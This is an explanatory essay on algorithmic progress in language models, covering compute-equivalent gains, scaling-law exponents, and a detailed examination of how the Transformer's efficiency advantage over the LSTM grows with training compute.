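# Algorithmic gains that depend on compute, and how large a single AI insight is

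## What is an algorithmic gain, and why does its size matter?

An algorithmic improvement is a change in how developers design or train an AI model that gives the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same computation. It may be a new network design, a better rule for adjusting the network during training, or a better split of computation between a larger model and more training text. The algorithmic gain is the size of the improvement, which researchers usually state as a multiple of computation. A method with a 3x gain matches the older method's performance with a third of the computation.

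Most research on such gains concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers have trained them on much the same task, predicting text, since the early 2010s, so researchers can compare methods that are ten years apart. But the models also improved because developers trained them with far more computation, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in separating that effect from the effect of better methods.

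### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers run text through the network, compare its prediction for each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) put frontier models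 of that time at about 10^25 FLOP, roughly eight million times as much.

Loss measures the error in a model's predictions. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave the right token a probability of 10 percent every time would have a loss of 2.3. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many words can follow "she opened the", for example. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss is the part that no model could remove, and the reducible loss is the difference between the model's loss and a perfect model's.

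Researchers can't observe the irreducible part of the loss directly, so they infer it from how the loss levels off as models grow. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not yet get a meaningful value for language. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.9 for its web text, and the other fits it cites range from 1.68 to 2.01. If the irreducible loss is 1.9, even a perfect model would give the true next token a geometric mean probability of about 15 percent.

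A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how loss falls as training compute, model size or data grows. The usual form for compute is

loss = irreducible loss + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast the reducible loss falls. For one modern network design Gundlach and colleagues found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. At 10^16 FLOP the formula gives a reducible loss of 2.80 and a total loss of 4.70. With ten times the compute the reducible loss is 2.26 and the total 4.16. Each tenfold increase removes about 19 percent of whatever reducible loss remains, which is slow going: at that rate, halving the reducible loss takes some 1,700 times as much compute.

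On a plot of reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the law is a straight line and the exponent is its slope. Kaplan and colleagues found that such lines held over wide ranges, in some cases more than seven factors of ten. The law is still a fit to data, not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local description because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes.

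### The LSTM and the Transformer

Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM processes text in order, one token at a time, and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers as its memory. At each token, components called gates multiply the numbers by factors between zero and one, which keeps some old content and fades the rest, and then add new content. Anything the network uses from earlier text has to fit in this list. Each step also needs the result of the one before it, so developers cannot easily split the processing of one passage across many processors.

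The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the basis of current language models. It replaces the running memory with attention. For every token, the network computes a set of weights over the tokens before it and uses them to combine the information at those positions. A name 800 tokens back is as directly available as the previous word. During training, the network can process all the tokens of a passage at once, which makes training faster on modern chips but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a gain measured in training compute doesn't include this benefit. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, in passages of about a thousand tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but did worse on later tokens, as one would expect if their fixed-length memory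 is the weak point.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A drop in loss is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a mathematics test, and five points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such improvements into a common unit, training compute, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. They studied what developers add to a model after its main training run, such as the ability to use a web browser, but the calculation works for any improvement.

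1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, using the same compute C, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the second, higher performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Suppose the new method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 1 unit of compute. The old method reaches only 3.2 with 1 unit and needs 3 units to reach 3.0. The gain is 3x, and a developer who only needs a loss of 3.0 can save two thirds of the compute by switching.

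The third step is the hardest because it requires a model that usually nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20x. Davidson and colleagues were not very confident in any single figure. They also noted that a 5x gain on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the compute, since more training improves nearly everything while a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic.

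Ho and colleagues applied the same measure to methods used in the main training run, including the Transformer. They fitted a statistical model to published results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the Transformer lowered reducible loss by 4.6 percent. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, achieving this small reduction without the Transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute in their fit (95 percent interval: 3.3x to 45.7x).

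Researchers can also run experiments instead of analyzing old results. In an ablation, they take a working model, remove one component or revert it to an older version, and train again to see how much the component contributed. Gundlach and colleagues did this with the activation function, a simple nonlinear step inside each layer of the network, and found that the modern version gave a 1.17x gain over its predecessor. Ho and colleagues considered experiments better suited than their own method to measuring the size of a particular innovation, because published models differ from one another in many ways at once.

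### Effective compute and the single multiplier

A gain also works like extra compute. A developer who has 10^24 FLOP and a method with a gain of 3x gets the model that the old method would have produced with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, describes effective compute as the gain times the training compute. Effective compute can therefore grow even if physical compute doesn't. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explained in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that if new methods halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every year, effective compute doubles every year. For image recognition, they estimated a doubling from better algorithms about every nine months. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated about eight months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that pace gives a factor of about 22,000 from better algorithms.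 Physical compute in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

Calculations of this kind usually assume that each improvement has one multiplier, valid at every scale, and that the multipliers of different improvements multiply together. If one method gives 2x and another 3x, a developer who adopts both should get 6x. On the logarithmic plot, a constant multiplier makes the new method's line parallel to the old one and to its left. The structure of Ho and colleagues' main model keeps the multiplier nearly constant. The model puts the Transformer's gain at 6.6x for a run of 10^22 FLOP and at 7.2x for a run a thousand times larger.

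The assumption that a gain is the same at every scale is convenient. It lets a laboratory test an idea in a cheap run and apply the measured gain to its most expensive one, and it lets a forecaster summarize a decade of separate inventions as a single annual rate. Some evidence also supported it. Kaplan and colleagues had found that large changes in the proportions of a Transformer, such as making it much wider and shallower, altered the loss by only a few percent when the number of parameters stayed the same. Several other groups, whose work Gundlach and colleagues review, had reported that scaling exponents barely changed with the architecture or the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training).

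### Why size matters

People who try to forecast AI progress disagree about how large single insights are. The lumpy view is that a few large insights account for most progress, and the granular view is that progress is the sum of many small improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and once in a while 10x. It takes about thirteen 1.2x multipliers to equal one of 10x. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 1.2x idea is worth about two months of ordinary algorithmic progress and a 10x idea more than two years. If large insights account for most progress, a single discovery can put its owner far ahead of everyone else, or advance AI a long way in a short time. If small ones do, progress should be smoother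 and leads smaller. The disagreement also affects forecasts of what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. Josephson argues that the speed of that process depends on how easily such systems could find the rare large advances.

### Gains that grow with compute

Arguments about how large insights are rest on the assumption that each has a single size, which is doubtful for some important ones. Davidson and colleagues noticed that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step, tends to help larger models more, and they left open how the gains they reported would change with training compute. Ho and colleagues gave a similar caution about their 22,000x figure. No pair of models in their data showed a gain that large, and they noted that the LSTM can be the more efficient architecture at small scales.

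Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a larger training run with either architecture. In Ho and colleagues' terms, the Transformer is worth about two years of algorithmic progress at the first loss and more than three at the second.

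## How can a gain grow or shrink with compute?

The LSTM needs 7.9x as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss and 29x as much to reach another, so the Transformer's gain varies with compute. Gundlach and colleagues define such a gain as a function f of the compute C used by a run with the old method. The new method matches that run with C/f(C). The usual single multiplier is the value of f at one chosen C.

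A developer who has already switched knows the new method's compute budget, so it is often more convenient to write the gain as a function of that budget. Both versions describe the same two curves but give different numbers for the same C.

### Deriving the gain from two scaling laws

Suppose that each method follows a scaling law and that both have the same irreducible loss. The second assumption is reasonable because the irreducible loss belongs to the text, not to the network. Write the reducible losses as

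old method: A × C^(−a)

new method: B × C^(−b)

With a budget of C, the new method reaches a reducible loss of B × C^(−b). The old method reaches the same loss with some other amount of compute, C′, for which

A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving for C′ gives (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a), and dividing by C gives the gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

Only the last factor depends on compute. If the exponents are equal, that factor is 1 and the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) at every scale. If the new method's curve is steeper (b larger than a), the gain grows with compute. If it is shallower, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, at which point the new method is the worse choice.

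The gain grows with compute if, for example, an old method has exponent a = 0.06, a new one has exponent b = 0.08, and their loss curves meet at 10^16 FLOP. Then b/a − 1 is one third, so every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. Losses are relative to the loss at the crossing point.

| New method's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, new method | Reducible loss, old method, same compute | Compute the old method needs to match | Gain |
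|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.74 | 1.51 | 10^12 | 0.1x |
| 10^16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10^16 | 1x |
| 10^19 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 10^20 | 10x |
| 10^22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 10^24 | 100x |

At 10^22 FLOP, the new method's reducible loss is only about a quarter lower than the old method's, but the old method's loss falls so slowly with compute that it would need a hundred times as much compute to reach the same loss. A researcher who compared the two only at 10^13 FLOP would have rejected the new method.

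The gain depends on the ratio of the exponents, not their difference. Exponents of 0.30 and 0.32 also differ by 0.02, but a thousandfold increase in compute then raises the gain by a factor of about 1.6, not 10. Because language models have small exponents, even a slight difference in slope can change the gain a great deal over the range of compute that developers have covered.

A gain shrinks with compute when the new method has the smaller exponent. Suppose the old method has exponent 0.08, the new one has 0.06, and the gain is 10x at 10^16 FLOP. The gain falls to 3.2x at 10^18 FLOP and disappears at 10^20. By 10^22, the new method needs about three times as much compute as the old one.

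Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain function may be undefined if the old method levels off, because there are then losses that the old method cannot reach with any amount of compute. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with training data in place of compute. A speech-recognition network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. More recordings would not have let the smaller network match the larger one.

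Gains need not follow a power law either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities proportionally, but only while there is enough training compute to use them. Past that limit, better algorithms add nothing to capabilities until training compute increases.

These distinctions affect both estimates of progress and choices between methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a straight line to relate a model's capability to the logarithm of its training compute. Its main estimate makes the usual assumption that better algorithms shift the line without changing its slope. An innovation that made the line steeper would add more capability to a large training run than to a small one. Distinguishing a shift from a change in slope requires direct evidence from runs with very different amounts of compute,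 which the paper leaves for future work.

### A precedent from ordinary computer science

Computer scientists have long worked with improvements whose size depends on the size of the input. Bubble sort orders a list of n items by repeatedly comparing neighbors and swapping those in the wrong order, which takes on the order of n² steps. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and merges them, which takes on the order of n log n steps. Ignoring constants, merge sort is faster by a factor of n/log n, which is about 100 for a thousand items and 50,000 for a million.

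*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) applies this reasoning to 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. Sherry and Thompson assembled the families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and calculated the improvements from the number of steps each algorithm needs in the worst case rather than from measured running times. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the improvement is 15x with a hundred items and about 4 million x with a hundred million.

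Sherry and Thompson also compared improvements in algorithms with improvements in computer hardware, and the result depends heavily on the problem size, n. Only 18 percent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware when n is one thousand, compared with 30 percent at one million and 43 percent at one billion. The median family improved by 6 percent a year at one thousand and 28 percent a year at one billion, though both calculations use the same discoveries and dates. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, so a large n doesn't help where nobody has found a better algorithm.

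Constant factors can matter too. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors multiply sufficiently large matrices in fewer steps than older methods. But their constant factors are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented these algorithms. In the formula above, this is a steeper curve with a B so much larger than A that the crossing point lies beyond any practical size. This case seems to be an exception. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the constants for 65 percent of the families, and including them hardly changed the results.

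Counting steps gives a sorting algorithm's growth rate, but a neural network's scaling exponent has to be estimated by fitting a curve to experimental results. Researchers disagree about whether a new architecture can change that exponent.

### The evidence for fixed exponents

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on successively larger samples of the same data. For next-word prediction, they compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, another recurrent architecture. Loss fell as a power law in dataset size, with an exponent of about 0.066 for both, to within one percent. For models that predict text one character at a time, they compared two optimizers, plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The exponents were 0.094 and 0.095, and Adam lowered the loss by about 5 percent throughout. "We have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent," they wrote. They suggested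 that researchers could therefore look for better architectures on small datasets and expect about the same relative improvement on large ones.

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, reached a similar conclusion for machine translation, using 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three designs of about 300 million parameters each: a standard translation Transformer, a Transformer of the kind used in chatbots, and a hybrid in which a Transformer reads the source sentence and an LSTM writes the translation. The same exponent, 0.285, fitted all three. The fitted constants imply that the hybrid needs about 8 percent more data than the standard Transformer to reach any given loss, as long as data, not model size, is the bottleneck.

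These careful experiments don't settle the question for compute-equivalent gains. Hestness and colleagues tested no Transformers. Bansal and colleagues' hybrid is half Transformer, and they wrote that they did not know whether the finding would hold for very different classes of architecture.

Both groups also measured loss against the amount of data, but designs with equal slopes in data can have unequal slopes in compute, because compute also depends on model size. In Hestness and colleagues' experiments, the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for LSTMs with two layers and as the 0.78 power for LSTMs with four. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the shared data exponent of 0.066 gives a compute exponent of about 0.039 for two layers and 0.037 for four. The four-layer design would then, by the gain formula, lose about 30 percent of its efficiency relative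 to the two-layer design with each thousandfold increase in compute. This calculation is rough, since the model-size exponents are uncertain by several percent, but it shows that a gain can change with compute even when the data slopes are equal.

### What sets the exponent?

Most theories attribute the exponent to the data. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. A photograph may have a million pixels, but most combinations of pixels don't look like anything. If the data really vary in d independent ways, they lie on a d-dimensional surface, and the network approximates a function on that surface. With more parameters, it can divide the surface into smaller patches and fit each one more closely. Halving the width of the patches takes about 2^d times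 as many patches, so loss falls slowly when d is large. Their formula has no term for the architecture. It predicts that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 4/d, which is 0.2 for 20 dimensions and 0.1 for 40.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, develops this line of theory. Bansal and colleagues cite it for image experiments in which changing the inputs changed the exponent but changing the outputs did not. In their own translation experiments, replacing human translations with text from a translation model lowered the exponent from about 0.28 to 0.19.

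Another group of theories starts from how often the things a model can learn, such as facts and skills, occur in text. Liu and Gore (2026), who reject this view, summarize it in *Neural Scaling Universality*. A few of these things are very common, while most are rare. If their frequencies follow a power law and the model learns the common ones first, each further increase in scale adds rarer and less useful ones, and the loss also falls as a power law. The exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies drop. Gundlach and colleagues count the quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) and Jonathan Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), among the works that treat data as the main driver.

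Until recently, such theories could explain why there is a power law but could not predict its exponent for actual text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) claims to give the first theory that can, for the case in which data is the limiting factor. It uses two measurements of the text alone: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how much the uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is included. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style Transformers on a collection of children's stories and on Wikipedia text.

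This is probably the best evidence that the data determines the exponent, but all the networks were Transformers. If much of the improvement comes from using longer context, a network that cannot use it may have a lower exponent on the same text. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs had this weakness, since they fell behind Transformers on tokens late in a passage.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) complicates the frequency explanation by reporting scaling laws for networks trained on random walks over graphs, even when the data had no power-law correlations. A power law in the loss therefore does not require one in the data. The data still matter, because the exponents fell as the data became more complex, from simple word pairs to natural language.

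Liu and Gore go further and argue that neither the data nor the details of the architecture have much effect on the exponent. They trace it to three mechanisms in current language models:

- The error from incomplete training falls as the cube root of training time, because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities.
- The error from limited width falls in inverse proportion to width, because the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and they interfere with one another.
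- The error from limited depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, because similar layers average out one another's errors.

The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth. At the best proportions, width and depth each grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, so the error from model size falls in inverse proportion to that cube root. Training time is roughly proportional to data. With the best split of compute, parameters and data then both grow as the square root of compute, which gives a compute exponent of one half times one third, or 1/6.

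If every Transformer has this exponent, any improvement within the family gives a gain of (A/B)^6, which doesn't change with compute. A method that cuts the constant by 10 percent would give a gain of about 1.9x on a laptop or in a data center, at least once the models are large enough for the theory to apply.

The formula fits the published losses of three families of models well, but Liu and Gore acknowledge in their position paper that the hypothesis needs more verification. The predicted exponent of one sixth, about 0.167, is close to the 0.154 implied by the original fit for Chinchilla, one of the three families. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their modern Transformer, and they cite another group that found 0.092 to 0.106. They attribute the difference from Chinchilla to different text and a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In Liu and Gore's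 theory, though, such differences should mostly change the constants, not the exponent. The best defense of the theory is probably that it describes large, well-trained models, while Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers had fewer than 30 million parameters.

### Can architecture change the exponent after all?

In a theory where the data determine the exponent, architecture can still have some effect on it. Bansal and colleagues describe the relevant quantity as the dimension of the data as the model represents it, so a network that represented the same data in fewer dimensions would have a steeper curve.

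*Coupled Scaling* (2026), an overview of such results, cites examples outside language. One is work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Some networks have this symmetry built in, while others must learn it from examples. Building in the symmetry that suits the task changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. The overview also cites a theoretical result by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, in which networks that learn new features during training have better exponents than networks that keep their initial features. This advantage appears mainly on tasks for which the initial features are a poor match, and there is little difference on easier tasks.

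Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested this directly for language models by measuring loss against training compute. They trained a standard Transformer and several variants at a series of sizes, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. One variant adds a simple operation between groups of layers that rescales the running signal and mixes the output of the early layers back in. It has the same number of parameters and uses the same compute as the standard Transformer, but its gain rose from 1.12x at the bottom of the range to 1.25x at the top. Another variant also makes the network deeper partway through training by copying its middle layers, and its gain rose from 1.30x to 1.55x. A network that was deeper from the start, without the extra operation, had a flat gain of 1.08x.

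Some changes to a Transformer seem to alter the slope, though not by much. A rise from 1.30x to 1.55x over a hundredfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent about 4 percent larger, and the gain grows by about 9 percent for each tenfold increase. To check that the trend continued, Chen and colleagues trained a growing network of 7.4 billion parameters with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, beyond the range of their fits. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They calculated the 1.8x gain at that scale from the fitted curves of the two designs, not from the run itself. Their 2.7x gain at 10^25 FLOP extends the same curves across almost four more orders of magnitude.

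Effects this small are easy to miss or to produce by accident. The best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and similar settings depend on a model's architecture and size. If researchers tune one method less well as models grow, its curve flattens regardless of its design. Chen and colleagues therefore tuned each variant separately. When they instead gave the variant with the added operation the standard Transformer's settings, its advantage in slope disappeared. They suggest that reusing settings in this way may be why earlier studies found no such advantage. Uneven tuning can also make a difference look larger than it is. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, a far wider gap than any in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent.

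## How fast does the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow?

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. If these are right, the gain formula implies that the Transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its training compute, and by about 15 with a thousandfold increase. Chen and colleagues found that the gain from their changes within the Transformer grows by only about 9 percent per tenfold increase. Whether the difference is really this large depends on how accurately Gundlach and colleagues measured the two exponents, especially the LSTM's.

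### The experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of network on C4, a public collection of web text. The Modern Transformer uses components that are common now, and the Retro Transformer reverts four of them to early practice. The LSTM is a plain single-layer network of a kind available in 2012.

They made each network larger by increasing its width, the number of values it holds for each token. The width ran from 32 to 256 for the Transformers, giving 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and from 32 to 384 for the LSTMs, giving 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The Transformers also became deeper, with one layer for every 16 units of width, while the LSTMs kept a single layer.

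All the networks read text in passages of 128 tokens. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that every run reached the point at which its size was most efficient. For each kind of network, Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes, fitted a trend to the results and used it to set the rate at every size. They put as much effort into this search for the LSTM as for the Transformers.

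Each run produces a curve of loss against compute. A power law was fitted to the lowest loss that any size of network reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upward, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the Modern Transformer's 0.093, so most of the difference in exponent from the LSTM came with the original architecture rather than later refinements.

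### Which gains lie within the data?

At six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP and the largest Transformer run about 2 × 10^17. Several of the published gains are for much larger runs. The table lists the published gains alongside the compute each network would need. The 15x in the second row comes from the fitted curves at the point where the LSTM data end.

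| Point of comparison | Transformer compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute to match (FLOP) | Gain | Distance beyond the largest LSTM run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 10^16 | 7.9x | none |
| Reducible loss of 2.9 | 6.6 × 10^15 | 10^17 | 15x | none |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 10^18 | 29x | 1 order of magnitude |
| Typical compute of 2017 | about 3 × 10^18 | about 2 × 10^20 | 77x | 3 orders |
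| Typical compute of 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | about 5 × 10^24 | 352x | nearly 8 orders |

The last two rows use the historical compute level as the Transformer's budget, the interpretation that best fits the published gains. The 352x figure is also for a less efficient Transformer than the other figures, one trained using the Kaplan rule, an early recommendation for dividing compute between model size and data.

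Only the rise from about 8x to about 15x lies within the range of the LSTM runs. Even the 7.9x figure relies on slightly extending a fitted line, because the Transformer reaches that loss with less compute than the fit covers. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 5.9x when they compared individual training curves instead of fitted lines. The 29x gain is for an LSTM run ten times larger than any they trained, and the 352x gain is for one about 50 million times larger.

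### How precise is the LSTM's exponent?

The LSTM fit starts at 10^16 FLOP and the runs end near 10^17, so the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 comes from about one order of magnitude of compute. Over that range, reducible loss falls by about 14 percent for the LSTM and about 19 percent for the Transformer, so the difference in slope amounts to a few percent in loss.

A small error at one end of such a short range has a large effect on the extrapolation. If better settings lowered the largest LSTM's reducible loss by 1 percent and changed nothing at 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM's exponent would rise from 0.067 to about 0.071, and the extrapolated gain would fall from 352x to roughly 100x. Making the LSTM's curve as steep as the Modern Transformer's would take a much larger error, about 6 percent. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the gain grows than they are for any particular size of gain at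 the scale of 2023.

The paper's own revision had the same pattern, slightly raising the gains near the data and roughly halving the one far from it. Between the first version and the current one, the gain rose from 6.3x to 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4, and from 26x to 29x at 2.5. The gain from switching to a Kaplan-rule Transformer at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP fell from 725x to 352x.

### Is the LSTM a fair baseline?

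The experiment overstates the Transformer's advantage if the LSTM was a weak example of its kind or if its settings became worse as it grew. Gundlach and colleagues made some choices that helped the LSTM. The standard recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset, but they had so much web text that memorization was not a problem. In a test at width 64, an LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it, so they trained without it.

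That change lowered the reducible loss by about 13 percent, more than twice the error that would remove the difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues found this setting but may have missed others. They came across very little research on how to scale LSTMs. Researchers spent years finding good ways to scale Transformers, and nobody seems to have made a comparable effort for the plain LSTM.

Using a single layer is easier to defend at these sizes. Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes and had a shallower slope. Using one layer is also consistent with an earlier speech experiment in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, where Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that an LSTM does best with about one layer for every 256 units of width.

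By the same rule, though, a much wider LSTM should have more layers, and developers of large LSTMs did use more. Google's translation system GNMT had eight layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, each with 1,024 LSTM cells, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). A line fitted to small single-layer LSTMs may therefore not predict how well a large, deep one could have performed.

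The parameters of the small networks are also distributed unusually. A language model needs a table with a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 tokens in this experiment. In the largest LSTM, which has width 384, the table takes up 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the LSTM layer itself. In the largest Transformer, the table takes up 12.9 million of about 29 million. As the networks grew, the share of parameters outside the table rose from almost nothing to more than half in the Transformer, but only to about 6 percent in the LSTM.

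Part of the measured difference in slope may therefore reflect how the two networks grew. Making a single-layer LSTM wider mostly enlarges its vocabulary table, while a Transformer that also becomes deeper gains many more parameters for processing the text. The table can affect scaling measurements in Transformers too. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers with different numbers of layers followed separate trends when the parameter count included the table, and a single trend when it didn't. The failure of the two-layer LSTMs suggests that depth alone would not have let the LSTM keep up with the Transformer at these sizes, but it doesn't show what would happen in large models, where the table is a small part of the network.

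### Short passages

Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably helped them because they had less to remember. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs read passages of 1,024 tokens and fell behind mainly on later tokens. With longer passages, the Transformer's advantage in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments might well have been larger, and perhaps would have grown faster, since larger models make better use of distant text.

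Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of at least 5.9x in passages of 128 tokens, which is more than one might expect from Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where LSTMs did as well as Transformers on early tokens. However, Kaplan and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, in Gundlach and colleagues' fits, a Transformer with an 8x gain has a reducible loss only about 13 percent lower than an LSTM trained with the same compute.

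Longer passages also increase the work attention does for each token, while the LSTM's work per token stays the same. By Droppo and Elibol's count, attention over the passage takes more operations than the rest of a Transformer layer once the passage's length in tokens exceeds six times the network's width. At 128 tokens, all of Gundlach and colleagues' Transformers were below that point. A longer passage would therefore increase the gain only if the better predictions outweighed the extra operations.

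### The irreducible loss and the shape of the curve

Subtracting a fixed irreducible loss of 1.9 could distort the slopes if the true value is different. Raising the value makes both curves steeper, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio of the slopes, which determines how fast the gain grows. With irreducible losses from 1.3 to 2.2, the slopes of the fitted curves between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP give growth of between 2.2x and 2.7x per tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, compared with 2.4x at 1.9.

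A more serious possibility is that the LSTM levels off at a higher loss than the Transformer, since its limited memory may keep it above the irreducible loss of the text. Over a single order of magnitude, a curve with a small exponent looks almost the same as one with a larger exponent that levels off at a higher loss. An LSTM curve with the Transformer's exponent of 0.093 that levels off at about 2.8 would match the fitted LSTM curve to within 0.01 everywhere from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP.

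The two curves imply very different gains at larger scales. If the LSTM only has a smaller exponent, the gain keeps growing at a steady rate. If it has a floor of 2.8, the gain grows ever faster as the Transformer approaches that loss, and below it no amount of compute would let the LSTM catch up. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor, allowing any value between 1.3 and 2.2, they got close to 1.9 for the LSTM and for both Transformers. This is evidence against a floor of 2.8, but it is weak because the range is so small and the differences are so slight.

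Epoch AI raises this problem more generally in an essay on the first version of the paper. It objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude, and that the gain might not change with scale in the same way across that range. Two reasons to expect this are the size of the vocabulary table, which dominates the small LSTMs but would matter much less in large ones, and the single layer. Both would probably make the extrapolated gain too large, whereas a floor on the LSTM's loss would make it too small.

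### The same comparison in speech

Droppo and Elibol, who worked at Amazon Alexa, compared how the two architectures scale in a different field, speech. They trained networks on recorded speech to predict the next ten frames of sound, at 100 frames per second. The recordings came from a collection of 23,000 hours of voice commands. They added layers to the Transformer and, unlike Gundlach and colleagues, also to the LSTM as they widened it.

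The compute exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible loss therefore took about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 34 times as much with a Transformer. The same irreducible loss, 0.306, fitted both networks, as we would expect if the LSTM's loss has no higher floor than the Transformer's on this task.

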